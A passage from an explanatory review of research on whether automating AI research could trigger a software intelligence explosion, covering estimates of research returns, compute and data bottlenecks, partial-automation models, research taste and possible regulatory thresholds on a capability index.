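Some well-known estimates agree closely, but they measure such different things that their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, compares three that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months for the compute needed for a given level of performance. The first covers training compute, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third adjusts for falling hardware prices and uses only open models.

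Ho thinks that assuming progress of tenfold a year rather than threefold would raise estimates of r several-fold. The simple ratio gives an increase by a factor of about 2.1, which would raise Ho and Whitfill's estimate from 0.96 to about 2. But Ho also suspects that progress has sped up recently. If so, growth hasn't been steady, and researchers can't combine a recent rate of progress with older figures for research input.

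### Why better statistics may not help

Ho and Whitfill doubt that even a more careful analysis of the existing data could settle the value of r. Their first objection is that research input is hard to measure. AI researchers borrow ideas from other fields, so a count of papers on language models misses some of the work that improved them. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip past some layers of a neural network, and this idea owes a lot to computer vision. Counting only a company's own staff and chips has the same problem, because OpenAI, for example, also builds on academic research.

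The omission probably makes r look too low, because academic research has grown more slowly than the AI companies. Suppose efficiency and the companies' research input both triple each year, so that r is 1. If a broader count that included universities grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, r would be 2.7. However, many academic ideas may not work at the scale of the largest models, in which case the narrower count could be more accurate.

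Nobody knows which outside work to include. Adding every computer vision paper would add a lot of research that never helped language models. Economists have had the same trouble with older technologies. Bloom and colleagues, whose US productivity data Erdil and colleagues reused, wanted to study the falling price of light. They gave up because they couldn't find a way to count all the research behind it, which ranged from electric generators to LEDs.

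Their second objection is that the output data consist of little more than an average growth rate. To estimate r from it, Ho and Whitfill had to assume that software improved at a constant rate. They think the evidence for this is weak, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, may have sped up progress.

Ho and Whitfill also question the Jones law itself. Jones designed it for a whole economy, in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, research input could grow by several orders of magnitude within a few years, and nobody has tested the law under such conditions. The law sets no limit on parallel work, so it implies that unlimited researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, when in practice they would have to wait for experiments to finish. Epoch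 AI's *AI software progress* page lists a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that limits on dividing up and recombining work could delay an explosion even with millions of automated researchers.

The fitted exponents are another reason for doubt. In all four fields with a single growth rate, Erdil and colleagues' median estimate of λ was above one, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is still roughly right even if the data can't identify either exponent on its own.

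Finally, the model counts AI researchers but doesn't account for how much more a smarter one contributes. If intelligence is very valuable in research, the true r could be higher than the estimates. But if intelligence is also the output to measure, it has probably grown more slowly than efficiency, which would make r lower.

### The experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments because they let researchers control what changes. In one experiment, they would vary the algorithms and the training data separately to learn how much software progress comes from better data. If most of the progress comes from data, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, although AI might also learn to produce better data.

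In another proposed experiment, a company would give its researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how many improvements they found. This would show how far research can continue without more chips. Its proposers also want to know whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, researchers could replace large experiments with small ones.

Few organisations can afford to run such experiments at the scale of the largest models. Ho and Whitfill also accept that even good experimental data would not settle which growth model is right.

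In small-scale experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained language models with an older design, the LSTM, and with the newer Transformer, and compared how each improved with more compute. Their largest runs used about 10^18 calculations, and they extrapolated the results to 10^23, a hundred thousand times as many. They relied on other studies to estimate the contribution of better data instead of testing it. In February 2026 Ho was still calling for larger experiments that would also measure the effect of data and post-training.

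In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the randomised trial of compute budgets among the data they wanted. They describe it as expensive and suggest using AI labour in place of human researchers to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script randomised which version of Claude people used, so its results bear on the research response, a, and not on r.

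## Could shortages of chips, data or ideas hold feedback below one?

Once AI does all the research at a company, every improvement in software gives the company more AI researchers but no more chips, which it needs both to run the researchers and to do experiments. Testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research compute for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of models. If better software lets the AI researchers do more thinking but not more experiments, the research response, a, stays below one even after full automation.

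### When experiments carry half the weight

In the simplest case, thinking and experiments count equally. Let L stand for AI labour and K for the compute available for experiments:

research effort = L^0.5 × K^0.5

When software efficiency doubles, L doubles but K stays the same, so research effort rises by only 41 percent. This means a is 0.5, and feedback exceeds one only if the returns parameter, r, is greater than 2.

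Few estimates of r are that high. Davidson and Houlden, who use equal weights, get an r of 2.4 after their adjustments. Among the unadjusted central estimates, only those for SAT solvers and for algorithms of all kinds exceed 2, and neither is for AI.

Experiments could also have more than half the weight. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two-thirds, so a is one-third and r must exceed 3 for feedback strength to exceed one. Their highest estimate of r for language models, 1.89, would give a feedback strength of only 0.63.

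### How easily can thinking replace experiments?

With fixed weights, a stays at 0.5 however many AI researchers share the same chips. In practice, it could rise or fall. Researchers with more time to think might choose their experiments better and need fewer of them, or they might have to wait for chips. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. When this elasticity is near zero, the scarcer input limits the rate of progress.

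*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for lasting acceleration with a fixed supply of chips in three cases. The table gives the results in terms of r and a.

| Elasticity of substitution | What happens to a as AI labour grows | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Rises towards 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Stays equal to the weight of thinking | r × that weight > 1 |
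| Below 1 | Falls towards 0 | Ideas must get easier to find over time |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI. For practical purposes, an elasticity below one therefore rules out lasting acceleration, but not temporary acceleration.

### The argument from a speed limit

An elasticity below one also puts a ceiling on the pace of research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, sets out this argument before replying to it. It uses a standard formula from economics:

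research effort = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

If ρ is below zero, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as AI labour grows, and the fixed K^ρ term limits the total. With a ρ of −0.2 (an elasticity of about 0.83), even unlimited AI labour would make research only about 30 times as fast as today. Epoch AI pointed to an estimated elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Davidson takes estimates from across the economy to imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

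Feedback can fall below one long before research reaches its ceiling. The table below applies the formula with an elasticity of 0.83 and a fixed supply of chips.

| AI labour, compared with the start | Research effort, compared with the start | Research response (a) | r needed for feedback to pass one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
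| 100,000 | 20 | 0.09 | 11 |

If r were 2.4, feedback strength would start at 1.2 and fall below one once AI labour had grown a little more than fivefold.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, higher than most economic estimates. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas AI labour could grow by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that AI progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee.

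Another part of the reply is that companies need experiments rather than the chips themselves. If better software halves the compute that a training run needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Both inputs then grow together, and the supply of chips no longer caps progress.

A sceptic can answer that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs, which get bigger as the field advances. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips. Researchers can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than they could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

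In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) calls this a fair point but suspects that it leaves out how much "small" experiments have grown. A leading company's small experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, far more compute than researchers had a few years ago. Companies may have managed with fewer full-size experiments because their medium-size ones kept growing, and that growth would not continue on a fixed stock of chips.

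Davidson also thinks a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible, because unlimited AI labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of code. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could still believe the ceiling is low.

Davidson concludes that chips are unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages, because the formula gives similar research speeds for elasticities of 0.83 and 1 until AI labour has grown enormously. But similar speeds don't show that research would keep accelerating. In the table, the r needed for acceleration rises from 2 to 5 as AI labour grows a thousandfold, whereas it would stay at 2 with an elasticity of 1.

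Davidson's cautious overall estimate is a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

### What the spending of AI companies reveals

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research, meaning how easily compute and labor can replace each other. A company that minimizes its research costs will use more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, and it will shift further if the elasticity is higher. If wages double relative to the price of compute, the company would use four times as much compute per employee with an elasticity of 2, and the same amount as before with an elasticity of zero.

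They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff, wages, research compute and the price of renting chips. They fitted two versions of the model. In the first, the inputs to research are staff and compute, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. The second replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, and the estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

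Both versions start from the fact that companies have spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. One uses the price of compute itself, which has fallen a lot relative to wages. Since companies spent a larger share on compute as it got cheaper, it appears to replace staff. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which has risen relative to wages because training runs have grown so fast. Spending a larger share on experiments even as they got more expensive suggests that companies can't easily do without them.

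The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no historical data on research compute, so they assumed that each company's research compute was one-third of its training compute every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The first estimate has problems too. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should have made no difference, but it changed the answer completely. The estimate also falls from above one to 0.89 under a different calculation of the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar results.

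Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. An r slightly above one would be enough for a software intelligence explosion if the first version is right, but no realistic r would be enough if the second is right.

### Gains that depend on scale

A shortage of chips could also make discoveries less valuable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with training compute. In small training runs, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets suggests that the LSTM would need about 350 times as much compute as an early Transformer.

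The Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 percent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The other improvements they tested, such as better optimisers, together produced a gain of less than tenfold.

Training budgets grew about fourfold each year, so the Transformer looked more valuable every year even if nobody improved it. Measurements of algorithmic progress count this rise in value as new progress. If the stock of chips stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop, and estimates from the historical record would overstate r for a software intelligence explosion. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

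Their largest model had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and they left out reasoning methods and post-training. However, Josephson's team at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion by reviewing published work and testing improvements on a model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at any size had the same combined effect as using about 3.5 times as much compute. Josephson estimates that the gain from the Transformer is 10 to 50 times at large scale.

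Chips also affect which discoveries researchers notice. Multi-query attention, a way to reduce the memory that a language model uses, looked unimpressive in 2019 because researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare. It became important once models grew. An AI researcher with a fixed stock of chips might similarly reject an idea that would be important for the next generation of models.

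### Would researchers have found different algorithms?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual model, in which better algorithms multiply the value of any amount of compute, is wrong about the past. In an appendix they write down an extreme alternative:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

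Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the same evidence may reflect what researchers were looking for. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year, and so had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute. If the supply of chips stopped growing, or if a company told its AI to improve itself using only the company's existing chips, research might focus more on such methods, as academic research already does to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that rapid self-improvement on a fixed supply of chips may still be possible.

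Most of the research this hypothesis describes hasn't happened. The nearest real case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to the best chips. According to Josephson, the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The shortage does seem to have encouraged efficiency. But the improvements that helped DeepSeek most also work best at large scale, so the case doesn't show that research could continue for long without more chips.

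### Data and the limits of software

Better data may explain much of what looks like better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text probably gives a one-time boost. Post-training data may be easier to expand, because AI systems could help design the exercises used to train later models. Data would then be another product of AI labour and would limit feedback much less, unless the useful data has to come from people or the physical world, in which case it would limit feedback in the same way as chips.

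Software also can't become more efficient forever. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much room for improvement remains by comparing AI with the human brain. They assume that training an AI able to do all AI research would take about 10,000 times as many calculations as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. They then add possible improvements on human learning, such as better teaching material, for a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Much of that total is guesswork.

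Even a distant ceiling on software improvement weakens feedback long before software reaches it. If feedback strength (r) starts at 1.2 and falls steadily as software approaches a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, it drops below one after software has improved about 70-fold.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts in which feedback rises above one while AI improves the parts of the system it is good at, then falls back below one.

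Suppose training a model takes two steps of 50 computing hours each, and AI can speed up only the second. Each time AI halves the second step, the total falls by less, from 100 hours to 75, then 62.5, then about 56, and it can never fall below 50. The first two halvings reduce the second step's share of the total from a half to a third and then to a fifth, and the benefit of speeding it up further shrinks in proportion. If feedback strength was 1.5 at the start and nothing else changed, it would be 1.0 after the first halving and 0.6 after the second.

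The spurt ends there unless AI also learns to improve the first step, which can start another spurt. The same can happen with tasks that only people can do.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check its results cheaply, such as making a model run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where a proper test is expensive. They cite a METR experiment from July 2026 in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to human labour on the same problem fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, and newer models may keep making progress for longer.

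A spurt could also be limited to a narrow set of abilities. AI might become very good at optimising algorithms and at other work that is easy to check, while its other abilities improve at an ordinary pace.

### A threshold that can be crossed more than once

A trigger set at a feedback strength of one is simplest if feedback crosses that level once and stays above it. Bottlenecks could make it cross several times, rising when AI learns to do another part of the work and falling when the remaining parts or the supply of chips limit feedback.

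Feedback could also rise above one without any change in the AI model. For example, if the company with an r of 2.4 and an elasticity of 0.83 has increased its AI labour tenfold on the same chips, its feedback strength is about 0.93. Doubling the compute available for experiments would raise that to about 1.01. Progress would then accelerate, but a threshold based on the model's capability would not detect the change.

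Such a rule would have to specify what happens when feedback falls back below one. If restrictions ended immediately, they could end just before AI learned to do the next part of the work and a new spurt began. If they were permanent, a brief spurt in something as narrow as code optimisation could lead to a long and expensive pause.

Ignoring temporary crossings would also be risky, because AI could advance a lot before feedback falls back below one. In Davidson and Houlden's model, feedback always ends below one, but they still estimate a roughly 60 percent chance that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in under a year.

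## How much of AI research must be automated before feedback passes one?

Human researchers can limit feedback, just as chips can. As long as some research tasks need a person, better AI speeds up only the rest, so the research response, a, depends on how much of the work AI can do. Growth models give different percentages for how much research must be automated before feedback passes one. The most detailed recent model implies that no such percentage exists, so a regulator may not be able to define the crossing level this way.

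### Starting from full automation

Eth and Davidson begin with AI that already does all the research and ask what would follow. Davidson and Houlden do the same in their model for Forethought, in which a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies the company's research labour by 900.

A model that starts at full automation can't show whether feedback would have passed one earlier, while people still did part of the work. Full automation is therefore the only level at which the crossing can occur in the model. Progress accelerates if feedback strength is above one at that point, but if it is below one, no further automation is left to raise it. Forethought also ran a variant in which AI increasingly speeds up software progress on the way to full automation, and the main results hardly changed.

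Full automation would also cause a one-off jump in the pace of research, which is easy to confuse with acceleration. Five AI researchers surveyed about this scenario expected AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden assume software progress becomes 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32.

The jump happens even if feedback strength is well below one. Suppose software efficiency doubled every three months before full automation, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and the pace then becomes 8 times as fast. The next doubling takes about 11 days. With a feedback strength of 0.6 and their assumptions about duplicated effort, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the one before. If feedback strength stays constant, the pace returns to its old level after 15 doublings. They take about 18 months, compared with 45 months at the old pace, and make the software about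 33,000 times as efficient. A trigger set at full automation would have applied to the company in this example, but one set at a feedback strength of one would not.

Gradual automation could also lower r before full automation arrives. Forethought gives the example of a system that can make software progress 30 times as fast. Slightly weaker systems may already have made it 10 times as fast and found many of the easy improvements, leaving less to find once research is fully automated.

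### A share of one over r

The simplest model of partial automation treats AI's weight in research as equal to the share of tasks it can do. If s is that share:

research effort = (AI labour)^s × (human labour)^(1−s)

A 1 percent increase in AI labour then raises research effort by s percent. With a fixed stock of chips, AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, so the research response, a, equals s. Feedback passes one when r × s exceeds one, so the automated share, s, must exceed 1/r.

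The table below applies this rule to some of the published estimates of r. The last column assumes that experiments have half the weight in research and that their compute is fixed. These assumptions halve a and double the required share.

| Estimate of r | Share needed if research is all thinking | Share needed if experiments have half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (chess engine) | Not reached | Not reached |
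| 0.96 (language models, from OpenAI's staff and compute) | Not reached | Not reached |
| 1.44 (computer vision) | 69% | Not reached |
| 1.89 (language models, from papers) | 53% | Not reached |
| 2.4 (implied by Davidson and Houlden's assumptions) | 42% | 83% |
| 4 (algorithms of all kinds) | 25% | 50% |

If the rule is right and r is well above one, waiting for full automation would mean acting too late. With an r of 1.89 and no shortage of experiments, feedback would pass one while people still did almost half the work.

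But the share in the rule is AI's weight in all research, which companies don't usually report. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, for example, but writing code is only one part of research. If coding had 30 percent of the weight and AI did 80 percent of the coding, AI's weight in research would be 24 percent, plus whatever it contributed to the other parts.

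The rule also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between tasks, so that more work on one task can always make up for less on another. AI research often doesn't work that way, because a thousand extra training scripts are little use if nobody has time to decide which experiments to run.

### When the remaining tasks hold research back

Tadepalli drops that assumption. In this model, AI research consists of many tasks, some of which only people can do. The company divides a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips for running AI among the tasks to get as much research done as possible. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one, so more work on one task only partly makes up for a lack of work on another.

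AI can improve in *capability*, the share of tasks it can do at all, or in *efficiency*, how much work it does per chip on those tasks. Doing a task better counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli assumes that an excellent result on one task is worth the same as several adequate ones.

With an elasticity of 0.5, which is at the low end of the range that similar models use, the formula is fairly simple. If s is the automated share, X the amount of AI labour (measured in human researchers) and L the number of human researchers:

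research effort = 1 / (s²/X + (1−s)²/L)

This applies when there is enough AI labour to do all the tasks AI can do. Otherwise, people also do some of those tasks, and research effort is X + L.

If r is 1.4, the 1/r rule puts the crossing at 71 percent automation, so a company with 100 human researchers that has automated 80 percent of its tasks would be past it. The next table shows what happens to this company as its AI becomes more efficient but doesn't learn any new tasks.

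| AI labour, in human researchers | Research effort | Research response (a) | Feedback strength if r is 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 500 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 4,000 | 1,786 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 40,000 | 2,404 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The company's feedback strength starts above one but falls back to one when AI labour reaches 640, only 60 percent more than at the start. However much AI labour the company adds, research effort can't exceed 2,500, because the 100 people still have to do a fifth of the tasks. Economists call this the Baumol effect. As some tasks become cheap, the others make up more and more of the cost and eventually limit overall growth.

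In Tadepalli's model, if the share of tasks AI can do is fixed, the research response never exceeds that share. The two are equal only when AI does every task it can, people do the rest, and each task gets the same amount of work. So if automation stops at some percentage, that percentage must be at least 1/r for feedback to pass one, and even a much higher percentage would not keep feedback above one for long.

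### Why better capability isn't enough either

Now suppose the AI learns new tasks but doesn't become more efficient. The company with 100 people and 400 researchers' worth of AI labour has a research effort of 500. If its AI learned to do every remaining task, research effort would still be 500, because the same chips would have to cover more tasks.

In a company with more AI labour, equivalent to 4,000 researchers, research effort would rise from 1,786 to 4,100 if the AI learned every task. Effort would then stay at 4,100 while ideas kept getting harder to find, so progress would slow.

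Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because on a fixed stock of chips they are the only source of additional AI researchers.

### Two returns instead of one

The model therefore has two conditions, each with its own version of r. In both, λ reflects duplicated effort and β how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in the Jones law. When AI technology improves by 1 percent, AI labour grows by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. With σ as the elasticity of substitution between tasks:

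efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

The efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling on research effort doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. This ceiling is the most research effort a company could achieve with its current staff and unlimited AI labour, and it was 2,500 for the company in the table.

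Acceleration is self-sustaining only if efficiency returns and capability returns both exceed one. Over time, feedback strength approaches the smaller of the two, so high returns of one kind can't offset low returns of the other. If a company's efficiency returns are 0.9 and its capability returns are 3, its feedback strength approaches 0.9. A regulator who limited how fast the company's AI learned new tasks would do little to slow the company in the long run, unless the limit brought capability returns below 0.9.

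Both returns can be estimated from growth rates. The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, the same ratio researchers use to estimate r. The capability returns are the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, divided by the growth rate of research input times (1−σ).

Suppose research input has been doubling every year and the elasticity is 0.5. To meet both conditions, each year AI efficiency must more than double and the human-only share must shrink by more than 29 percent. If people are needed for 40 percent of tasks today, that share would have to fall below 28 percent next year and 20 percent the year after. If the elasticity were close to zero, the share would have to halve every year, because each remaining human task would hold back research more.

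### From a level to a speed

Neither condition depends on how much research AI has already automated. A fall in the human-only share from 40 to 28 percent counts the same as a fall from 4 to 2.8 percent, because both are 30 percent reductions. Tadepalli therefore gets self-sustaining acceleration even though people always do some of the research.

The returns determine only the long-run strength of the feedback. At any moment, its strength also depends on the automated share and the amount of AI labour, so a company with less automation can have stronger feedback. Suppose two companies each have 100 human researchers, efficiency returns of 1.2, capability returns of 2 and an elasticity of 0.5.

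One lab has automated half of its research tasks and has AI labour equivalent to 400 researchers. Its people are the bottleneck, so each newly automated task frees them for work only they can do. Its feedback strength is about 1.4.

The other has automated 90 percent of its tasks but has only 200 researchers' worth of AI labour. It has more tasks for AI than its AI can handle, so automating another task would not help. Its feedback strength is 0.8 and passes one when its AI labour reaches 500 researchers' worth, by which time it has automated about 95 percent of its tasks.

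Both companies end up with a feedback strength of 1.2. A level trigger at 75 percent would have been too late for one and too early for the other.

The automated share is also hard to observe because no complete list of AI research tasks exists. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each, but Tadepalli could not use this work because the company published only the totals. Tadepalli instead infers the speed of automation from METR's time horizons, assuming that each doubling of the time horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. In Tadepalli's central estimates, the capability returns are well above one and the efficiency returns are only slightly above one.

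A rule based on speed is harder to write than one based on a capability level. A regulator would need at least two measurements, made in the same way at different times, and a reason to think the trend between them will continue. Tadepalli's model holds η and μ constant, so the trend continues by assumption. If AI automates the easy tasks first and then stalls, the capability returns measured before the stall will overstate the returns after it.

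### What Tadepalli leaves out

The chips in this model run only AI researchers, not experiments, so a shortage of compute for experiments can't hold research back. Tadepalli calls the paper a theory of how AI labour can contribute to an explosion, not a complete account of compute. Adding experiments would make both conditions harder to meet.

The model also treats AI becoming better than the best human researchers at choosing what to work on as only an efficiency gain on one task. Very good choices could improve every other part of research too, in which case the model would understate feedback.

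The model excludes full automation, though some experts expect AI to come close to it within a few years. If AI learned every task, human labor would no longer limit research and the capability condition would not apply. The efficiency returns would still have to exceed one, the same condition Eth and Davidson start from.

### Adding hardware and the wider economy

Tadepalli keeps the stock of chips fixed because new chips probably take too long to matter during a software intelligence explosion. Over several years, however, slower feedback loops through hardware and the wider economy could add to the feedback from software.

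*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of sectors in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Automation strengthens the technological feedback between sectors. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. Automation also strengthens economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

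The condition applies to all the feedback routes combined. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software leads to a further 0.8 percent improvement through software research alone. The same initial improvement also makes chips 0.5 percent better, and each 1 percent improvement in chips makes software 0.6 percent better, so the route through chips adds another 0.3 percent. The total is 1.1 percent, so progress accelerates even though neither route would be enough by itself.

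World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at the point where each dollar the economy spends on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar of output. That output can come from ordinary work, such as making products, as well as from research.

In the economists' simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI progress, growth reaches infinity within six years when software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5 percent automated. Toby Ord's objection to continuous equations applies here too, so the date is better read as a sign of rapid acceleration than as a forecast. The 5 percent assumption is more useful, since it suggests that the rest of the economy could contribute to an explosion while people still do nearly all of its work.

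However, the simulation assumes that AI automates all software research, so it does not show how much must be automated. The economists also find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI automates tasks fast enough. The speed of automation also matters in Tadepalli's model.

A threshold based on an AI company's own research could miss this kind of crossing, because the share of that research that is automated might not change while chip designers and manufacturers adopted AI. But chip factories take time to build, so a government would probably have more warning than of a software-only explosion.

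### The role of research judgement

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, doesn't place the crossing at a share of tasks. Its model separates the skill of writing code from *research taste*, which is the ability to choose research directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides progress into three stages:

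- AI automates coding, ending with an "Automated Coder" that can replace a company's whole coding staff.
- AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. This "Superhuman AI Researcher" can do all AI research without people.
- AI improves itself, until it approaches the limits of intelligence or runs short of compute.

Automated coding doesn't lead to lasting acceleration by itself. It lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company still needs chips to run them, so further improvements in coding matter less and less, even though the speed-up in coding is large. The AI Futures Project's 2026 update defines an Automated Coder as AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, expects AI to be making coding about 20 times as fast by the time it reaches that level.

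Better research taste partly makes up for the shortage of chips because it makes each experiment more valuable. The model multiplies research taste by the rate of experiments to get research effort. Once the rate of experiments has levelled off, the research response, a, is roughly the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of software efficiency. If each doubling of efficiency makes further progress 1.5 times as hard, taste must become more than 1.5 times as good over the same doubling for progress to accelerate. The AI Futures Project calls acceleration from taste alone a "taste-only singularity", and it drives most of the fastest explosions in the simulations.

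AI taste adds little while most human researchers still have better judgement, because the company would keep relying on them. In the model, any lasting rise in feedback above one therefore comes after the Automated Coder, around the time AI overtakes human researchers in taste. Whether this happens depends on how fast taste keeps improving. In some simulations, the explosion fizzles out after AI has taken over all the research, and further progress needs more chips.

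According to Forethought, an earlier analysis for *AI 2027*, a scenario from the same group, estimated that a superhuman coder would make software progress 5 times as fast and a superhuman researcher would make it 417 times as fast. The gap suggests how much the forecasters think research taste is worth. If these estimates are even roughly right, a company could automate nearly all its coding, and most of its working hours, before the most important part of the feedback began.

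METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats research taste and software engineering as one skill, which limits what it can forecast. It predicts when AI will automate research but not how fast progress will be afterwards. METR warns that if superhuman taste makes AI development many times more efficient, progress could be faster than its model predicts. A company could reach 99 percent automation with feedback strength either above or below one.

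There is much less evidence on taste than on efficiency. The AI Futures Project relies largely on its forecasters' judgement, and their central estimates of how quickly AI taste improves range from 2.3 to 3 on the model's scale. Eli Lifland raised his estimate from 2.1 to 2.3 because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. The evaluation's preliminary results suggest that Claude Opus 5 already matches human experts in research taste on tasks whose results can be checked.

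The 2026 update also lowered the estimated probability of very fast explosions. In the earlier version, new algorithms improved the company's AI immediately, but the update includes the time needed to train a model with them. This delay slows the acceleration somewhat but doesn't change whether improvements in research taste outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

If the P-Zero result also holds for research that is harder to check, AI's research taste may not be far behind its coding. Feedback would then pass one soon after the Automated Coder, and a trigger set at fully automated coding would give little warning. If AI's taste is good only where results are easy to check, the same trigger could be met years before feedback passes one.

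## What would the threshold look like on a capability index, and have current models reached it?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that feedback strength reaches one, and AI progress becomes self-sustaining, if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raises a company's research effort by at least 15 percent. They estimate that each point raised it by about 9 percent between February 2025 and May 2026, and they consider that estimate generous. On these figures, AI research had not crossed the threshold by May 2026. But every number in the calculation is uncertain, and some published alternatives would reverse the conclusion.

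### Where the 15 percent comes from

Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires the product of three terms to exceed one. They set the return to research, r, at 1, with software efficiency and research inputs both tripling each year.

They use 6.5 for the response of capability to software. They had no direct measurement, so they fitted a line to Epoch AI's data on the ECI scores and training compute of many models. On this line, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency would add the same amount.

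They have almost no evidence on the response of research effort to capability, so they work out how large it would need to be:

research effort gained per ECI point > 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 15 percent

Gaining one ECI point takes about 15 percent better software. If r is 1, software that is 15 percent better needs 15 percent more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. The next point takes as long as the last one if the new model adds exactly that much effort, and less time if it adds more.

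Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.8, which at the time scored one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

### The estimate of 9 percent

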